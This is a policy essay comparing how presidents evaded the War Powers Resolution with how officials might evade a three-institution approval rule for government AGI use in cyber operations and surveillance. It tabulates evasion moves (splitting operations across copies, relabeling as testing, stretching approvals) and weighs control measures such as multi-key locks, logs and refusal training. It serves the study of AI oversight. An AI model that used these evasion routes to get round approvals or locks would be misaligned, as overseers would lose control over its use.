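The memorandum reduces this problem by listing uses that it presumes to be high-impact, including some in law enforcement and public benefits. A system with a listed use counts as high-impact unless the agency determines that it does not meet the definition. This is a better default than New York's, where an employer that decides the law does not apply does not have to file anything.

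An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency has to track its waivers and report them to the budget office. That leaves a record for Congress or a journalist to examine, but the officer works for the agency that wants to use the system.

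This wording is ambiguous and would make evasion easy, but it does not prove that any agency has misclassified a system. If an agency's public inventory lists few high-impact systems, the agency could be using AI mostly to summarize documents, or it could be reading "principal basis" narrowly.

### Could an AI model do the classifying?

If officials have an interest in whether a use falls into a named category, an AI model could decide instead. A model could check every request before it runs, which no board or court could do. But it would have to apply the rule consistently, and in experiments in 2025, models often did not.

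*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem, Liao and colleagues, 2025) studied the written principles that AI companies use to guide their models' behavior. A panel of models judged whether each response in 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations followed a given rule. The study treated a rule as ambiguous where the models disagreed.

They then tried two remedies borrowed from law. First, they rewrote an ambiguous rule until the panel agreed more often, much as an agency clarifies a regulation. Separately, they kept the rule's wording but told the models how to interpret it, much as judges might agree to follow a statute's ordinary meaning. Both remedies made the judgments significantly more consistent.

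This is encouraging, but consistent answers can still be inaccurate, and whoever clarifies a rule's wording also decides what the rule means. If someone rewrote the War Powers Resolution to say that "hostilities" requires American casualties, a panel of models would agree about nearly every case, but the law would cover much less.

In *Not Ready for the Bench*, Purushothama, Min, Waldon and colleagues (2025) tested models on the ordinary meaning of legal texts. They asked the same question in different formats and found that changing the format alone could lead a model to a very different conclusion. The models' answers also matched human judgments only weakly to moderately, with large differences between models.

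These results come from models more than a year old, and current ones may be more consistent. The models had no operation to protect, so their disagreements reflect ambiguous rules and unstable models, not evasion. But an official who can rephrase the question until the model gives a convenient answer has much the same freedom Obama had over Libya, when he could choose among several legal opinions. A rule that relied on a model would need to fix the question in advance, specify who may change it, and require a record of every attempt.

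## What the war powers record predicts for AGI approval rules

Presidents have most often escaped the 60-day limit when its key word could be read in several ways, the administration that wanted to keep fighting chose the reading, and no one outside it could quickly overrule that choice. A rule requiring approval for named uses of AGI would probably start with the same weaknesses, so there is some reason to expect the same result.

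This inference rests mainly on one law in one country, and few scholars have examined it. The closest work is *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* (Deeks, 2020), which asks how legislatures could keep a say over war once states use cyber weapons that choose their own steps. It concludes that the War Powers Resolution would not apply to most cyber operations. Yet Deeks's later book on AI and national security proposes a duty to notify Congress that resembles the Resolution's, according to *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025). *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) warns that a president could interpret limits on government AI narrowly or ignore them. None of these works examines in detail how an approval rule for AGI could be avoided, so predictions about such a rule are reasoning by analogy rather than findings.

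### One rule and seven ways around it

Suppose a government runs its own AGI, and its rules require officials from three separate institutions to approve any use of the system for offensive cyber operations or domestic surveillance. The institutions might be the defense department, a court and a legislative committee.

The rule requires consent before the first use, so it doesn't allow a period of unapproved use like the Resolution's 60 days, but it would very likely come to allow one. Deeks found that most countries whose legislatures must approve force in advance make an exception for imminent attacks or emergencies. In Germany, for example, the government may act alone when danger is imminent but must then promptly ask parliament for approval.

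Governments can also decide that an expectation of prior approval does not cover what they want to do. In 2011 the British government accepted that the House of Commons should have a chance to debate military action beforehand, except in an emergency. The Commons voted down action in Syria in 2013, and in 2018 the government bombed Syrian chemical weapons sites without consulting the Commons first. The AGI rule assumed here therefore lets the government act in an emergency but makes it stop after 60 days if it lacks the three approvals.

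| Move | War powers precedent | What an official could say about the AGI | Wording that would block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the threshold | The 1975 letter, which tied "hostilities" to exchanges of fire | "Offensive" means destroying something, and the system only broke in | Cover any entry into a foreign network without the owner's consent, and any search of records on more than 100 residents |
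| Measuring risk only to one's own side | Libya and the boat strikes | None of our people were in danger | Count harm to anyone, wherever the operators are |
| Splitting | The Gulf tanker war | Each break-in was a separate operation | Add up all use against the same target over a year |
| Declaring the action over | The May 2026 letter on Iran | The system has gone quiet | An operation ends when the system has lost its access and all three approvers confirm it |
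| Stretching an old approval | "Associated forces" under the 2001 AUMF | This group works with one you approved | Name the target, purpose and system version, and set an expiry date |
| Relabeling | The Caracas raid as law enforcement | This is a test, or a police matter | Apply the rule whatever the purpose, and confine tests to the tester's own networks and invented data |
| Reading funding as consent | Kosovo | The legislature paid for it | Accept only a signed approval naming the operation, and bar spending without one |

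O'Keefe's plan would already block some of these moves. Under it, Congress would prohibit AI in certain government functions until it approved a particular system. He compares the prohibition to the Posse Comitatus Act, which keeps the regular military out of domestic law enforcement unless Congress or the Constitution expressly allows it. His suggested functions include domestic intelligence but not cyber operations abroad, so Congress would have to extend his list to match the invented rule.

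### Broader words catch more harmless work

It is easier to tell whether a system has entered a foreign network than whether it has done something "offensive". But a rule about entry would also cover ordinary spying, and three institutions could not carefully study every intrusion by a large intelligence agency. Deeks makes a similar objection to Jensen's proposal to extend the War Powers Resolution to violations of another country's sovereignty. She thinks the proposal might cover too many operations if Congress mainly wants a say in those that could escalate.

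Congress has already tried a narrower trigger, requiring the Pentagon to report certain cyber operations within 48 hours if they carry a medium or high probability of political retaliation, detection or collateral effects. This exempts much routine espionage, but the department that wants the operation also estimates those probabilities. An approval rule could instead send every foreign intrusion to the approvers' own staff, who would pick out the dangerous ones, though that staff would have to be large and work quickly.

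O'Keefe has no specific wording against a raised threshold. He names functions and leaves Congress to define them.

An AGI would make it even easier for officials to count only the danger to their own side, because there may be no crew near the target. Deeks quotes the law professor Matthew Waxman, who writes that if the main reason for a legislature to control war is the risk to American lives, cyberattacks "would barely register at all". Counting harm to anyone would fix this, but it requires forecasts that planners may get wrong. For example, a power cut could kill patients in a hospital the planners didn't know about. Cautious officials would therefore seek approval for some operations that turned out to be harmless.

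O'Keefe's prohibition mostly avoids this problem because it depends on what the government uses AI for, not on who is in danger. But he also proposes advance approval for classes of AI that seem unlikely to threaten liberty severely, which requires a judgment about risk. An official could argue that a surveillance tool belongs in such a class because it never leads directly to an arrest.

### Forty short operations

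Suppose the government uses the emergency exception to send an AGI into a foreign telephone company's network. The AGI works there in forty episodes of seven days each, with two-day breaks between them. It is active for 280 of 358 days, but no episode gets past day 7 of the 60-day limit.

If the rule adds up the days of activity against the same target, the first eight episodes use 56 days, and the operation reaches the limit on the fourth day of the ninth and has to stop on calendar day 76. The rule also burdens a government that is really responding to separate attacks. If one country attacked it nine times in a year and each response took a week, the government would reach the limit during the ninth response and need three approvals quickly.

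The government could also split an AGI's work in a way that an army would find hard to match. It could run forty copies of the system for one week, each in a different part of the company's network. They would do the same 280 days of work in seven days, so a count of calendar days would miss the split. The rule would have to count copies or computing power as well.

Even people with no reason to cheat may count differently. In *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), a podcast about her book, Deeks described an experiment in which 52 programmers wrote software to enforce a speed limit. One group followed the letter of the law, another its intent, and the third a detailed specification. Given the same driving data, the groups issued very different numbers of tickets, partly because they had to decide whether repeated speeding within a few miles was one violation or two.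 They differed this much even though "speed limit" is a much more precise term than "operation".

Patel points out another problem with copying war powers rules. They assume separate, identifiable actions, but an AI system that supports commanders may run around the clock. If a surveillance system never stops, officials could say that nothing after the first day was a new use.

O'Keefe's plan has no time limit that could be reset, so each unapproved use would violate the prohibition. It is weaker on updates, because many small permitted changes might together produce a system that Congress never examined. Requiring new tests after a certain amount of change would help, but it could delay an urgent security fix.

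### When an operation ends, and what an approval covers

A cyber operation can leave hidden code in a foreign network, and a surveillance operation can leave files on thousands of citizens. If officials declare the work over but keep the code or files, they can resume it almost at once. Requiring them to remove the code and delete the files would prevent that, but an intelligence agency could lose access that took years to gain. Deeks suggests the milder step of having legislatures ask where the military has positioned itself for future cyber operations, even when the immediate purpose is to gather intelligence.

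The emergency exception also tempts officials to make the opposite claim, that an emergency is *not* over. Rozenshtein counts more than 40 US national emergencies still in force. He expects that surveillance set up after an AI attack would outlast the crisis. The exception therefore needs a fixed end date, even though some emergencies will last longer. O'Keefe's plan has no emergency exception, so neither claim would help an official under it, but Congress might well add one.

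Naming the targets would have prevented most of the growth of the 2001 AUMF, and Congress has named them for some cyber operations. A 2018 law authorizes the military to respond to systematic cyberattacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. Deeks notes that the military must identify the attacker before it can rely on this law, which limits its use of autonomous systems. She adds that a fifth country might try to start a fight between the United States and one of the four by disguising its own attack as that country's.

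A criminal group can also evade a closed list by repeatedly changing its name. The approvers could let an approval cover the same people under a new name, but similar reasoning helped bring the Islamic State under the AUMF.

O'Keefe's plan does best against this move, because each approval would cover only one described system. He makes expiry dates optional, but the history of the AUMF is a good argument for making them compulsory.

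### Other names and other forms of consent

Kennedy called his blockade of Cuba a "quarantine", and Just Security notes that George H. W. Bush's administration also avoided the word "blockade" for its naval operations against Iraq in 1990. A milder label for an AI system may be partly true. In 2017 the Pentagon ordered a system called Voltron to find, patch and exploit software flaws. The contract described defensive uses, but the same system might also be able to attack.

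A rule that ignores purpose would cover such a tool whenever it left the government's own networks. Deeks also treats that boundary as important, because a tool that reaches outside is more likely to cause an escalation or hit the wrong target. But the government would need approval to pursue an intruder into a foreign server, except in an emergency, and testing only on invented data would make the tests less realistic.

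An official might avoid the restrictions in O'Keefe's plan by calling a use "testing," since he exempts testing and leaves Congress to define it. Calling it "law enforcement" would not work, because criminal investigations and prosecutions are among the uses he would restrict.

Wording alone may not stop officials from treating funding as consent, since section 8(a) of the War Powers Resolution did not stop the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) from doing so over Kosovo. The invented rule has an advantage here because it requires a court's consent, which Congress cannot give by passing a budget. A ban on spending without signed approval would be stronger still, but a late signature could cut off a defensive operation halfway through.

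O'Keefe would require explicit approval by statute, but he also wants Congress to fund prototypes generously, partly to attract vendors who might otherwise fear a later rejection. After several years, a government lawyer could cite that money as evidence that Congress wanted the system to be used. Each budget should therefore state that it pays only for development and testing.

### Why an AGI rule could work better

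The strongest reason to expect better compliance with an AGI approval rule is that a digital lock could enforce it. An AGI's network tools could stay locked until all three institutions had entered separate keys. A president who ignored the War Powers Resolution could keep fighting while lawyers argued, because Congress has no physical control over a bomber, but one who ignored this rule would have a system that did not work. The lock could also have levels. For example, Deeks cites a proposal to let a cyber weapon find targets on its own but require a person's confirmation before it attacks.

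The lock still needs a condition for opening. If it opens whenever an official types "reconnaissance", it enforces that official's reading of the rule. Locking every outside connection would avoid relying on labels, but it would also stop the system from checking a public website.

Whoever controls the computers might also remove the lock or train a copy without it. The technically enforced limits that *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends could survive a leader's pressure while an independent company runs the system, but they are much less likely to survive on a state AGI in a government data center. Separate institutions would need to control the hardware as well as the keys.

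Logs would help settle disputes about facts, such as whether forty supposedly separate operations used the same access and instructions. Deeks thinks a transparent algorithm might be easier to audit than a human decision-maker, although she expects legislators to struggle to follow what happened in a fast exchange between cyber systems. Logs would do less to settle disputes about what a word means. Many of the important facts about the Iran ceasefire were public, and the administration still said hostilities had ended.

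The system or its supplier could also refuse. Patel doubts that AI companies will restrain national security agencies, given how strongly they have promoted AI for defense. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in 2026 is a counterexample, but OpenAI announced its own deal within hours. A supplier cannot always refuse. Rozenshtein says the government used Meta's Llama 2 in 2025 to sort federal employees' replies to an email about resigning, and that Meta could not prevent this because the model was openly available. A system trained to refuse unlawful orders would add another check, unless the government could retrain it.

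### Why it could work worse

Rozenshtein imagines a cyberattack to show how little time approvers might have. At 3:47 a.m. a foreign military's AI probes the control systems of an American power grid. An American system detects the probe in 30 milliseconds and, under instructions written in advance, launches a counterattack less than a second later. Within three minutes it has disrupted the other country's air defenses and military communications, before an officer hears about it at 3:51 and the president hears at breakfast.

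Three officials could not review a decision made that quickly. The government would have to give up automatic counterattacks or get a class of them approved in advance. Such approval would be a standing permission, which officials could stretch as they did the AUMF. Deeks suggests ways to narrow such a permission, including naming the adversaries, limiting the effects and building in stops on escalation. The approvers could at least test a built-in stop before the system went into use, which nobody can do with a phrase like "all necessary and appropriate force".

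Secrecy would also be harder to overcome. Journalists can visit a bombed town, but as Deeks notes, a cyber operation has no war zone to visit. Even Congress struggled for months to see the classified policy on who approves American offensive cyber operations. Officials might also unintentionally misdescribe an AGI's plan to the person who must approve it. In 2013 the director of national intelligence admitted that the government had misdescribed a phone records program to a surveillance court. He said this was unintentional and came partly from the program's complexity, which left parts of the National Security Agency without a shared understanding of how it worked.

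Government lawyers may read the AGI rule as permitting whatever it doesn't restrict. *The Insidious War Powers Status Quo* (Ingber, 2024) describes how executive lawyers did this with the Constitution, inferring from Congress's power to declare war that the president may order anything short of war. They could similarly argue that because the AGI rule restricts only cyber operations and surveillance, every other use is lawful. The drafters could add a clause rejecting that inference, but the War Powers Resolution has a similar clause, and OLC still used the resolution's 60-day limit to help justify starting the Libya operation without a vote.

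A capable AI could make this kind of lawyering faster and more private. Over Libya, Obama could choose from only a few senior lawyers' opinions. A government with its own AGI could ask for fifty readings of "offensive" overnight and keep the most defensible one that allowed the operation. No lawyer would have to write it, so none could resign over it or tell a reporter. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a small group with sole access to advanced AI could use it to find legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. If the approvers had equal access to the system, they could use it to find objections to each reading.

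New abilities could also fall outside the named categories, much as drones weakened a test that depended on danger to troops. An AGI might shut down a foreign power company by persuading its engineers to make mistakes, without entering any network. It might also work out citizens' politics and movements from public information alone. Lawyers could plausibly say that the first is not a cyber operation and the second is not surveillance. The approvers could review the categories every year, but the government could use each new ability without approval until they added it.

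Waxman (2024), in *War Powers Reform*, argues that Congress restrains presidents through political pressure even when it cannot enforce a legal limit, so he sees less practical difference between strong and weak legal limits than many reformers do. He may be right about wars, but this pressure depends on people noticing an operation and caring about its consequences. People notice troop movements and casualties but not a secret search of phone records. In the podcast, Deeks said that AGI would probably magnify the oversight problems she described in today's AI.

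### Whether a perfect definition would have changed Libya or Iran

Some of these failures come from vague words and others from letting the government judge its own case. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, said on a Lawfare podcast that defining "hostilities" might close some loopholes. Libya is the best example. If the Resolution had contained the 2021 Senate bill's definition, Obama could not have relied on Koh's four factors. He would probably have accepted Jeh Johnson's plan to stop firing American missiles or asked Congress for a vote.

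A better definition would have made much less difference with Iran. Trump conceded that hostilities had begun, so a clearer definition of their start would not have mattered. A definition of their end would have made the May letter harder to defend, but the letter was already hard to defend under the executive's own 1975 test, and the administration apparently published no new explanation when the second 60 days ran out. A perfect definition might have won a few more votes in Congress, but 34 senators could still have sustained a veto.

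A vague word can work better when someone outside the government decides what it means. Deeks reports that Germany's Constitutional Court has required parliament's prior approval for "non-defensive" deployments abroad. Lawyers could stretch "non-defensive" as easily as "hostilities". American courts also interpreted "supply chain risk", and although one of them sided with the Pentagon, a court made the decision in both cases.

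The most useful change to the AGI rule would therefore be to let the approvers decide which tasks it covers. Operators would submit every task that involved a foreign network or residents' records, and one of the three institutions, such as the court, would have a day to decide whether the task needed all three approvals. If it did not answer in that time, the system would stay locked. The term "offensive" would still be vague, but the people who wanted to act could no longer interpret it in their own favor.

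This would delay many harmless tasks, and a hostile court could obstruct the government by classifying every task as offensive. Letting two of the three institutions overrule the court would reduce that danger but take more time. The approvers would still need reasonably clear wording, because outsiders sometimes decline to apply a vague word, as Judge Silberman did with "hostilities" in the Kosovo case.
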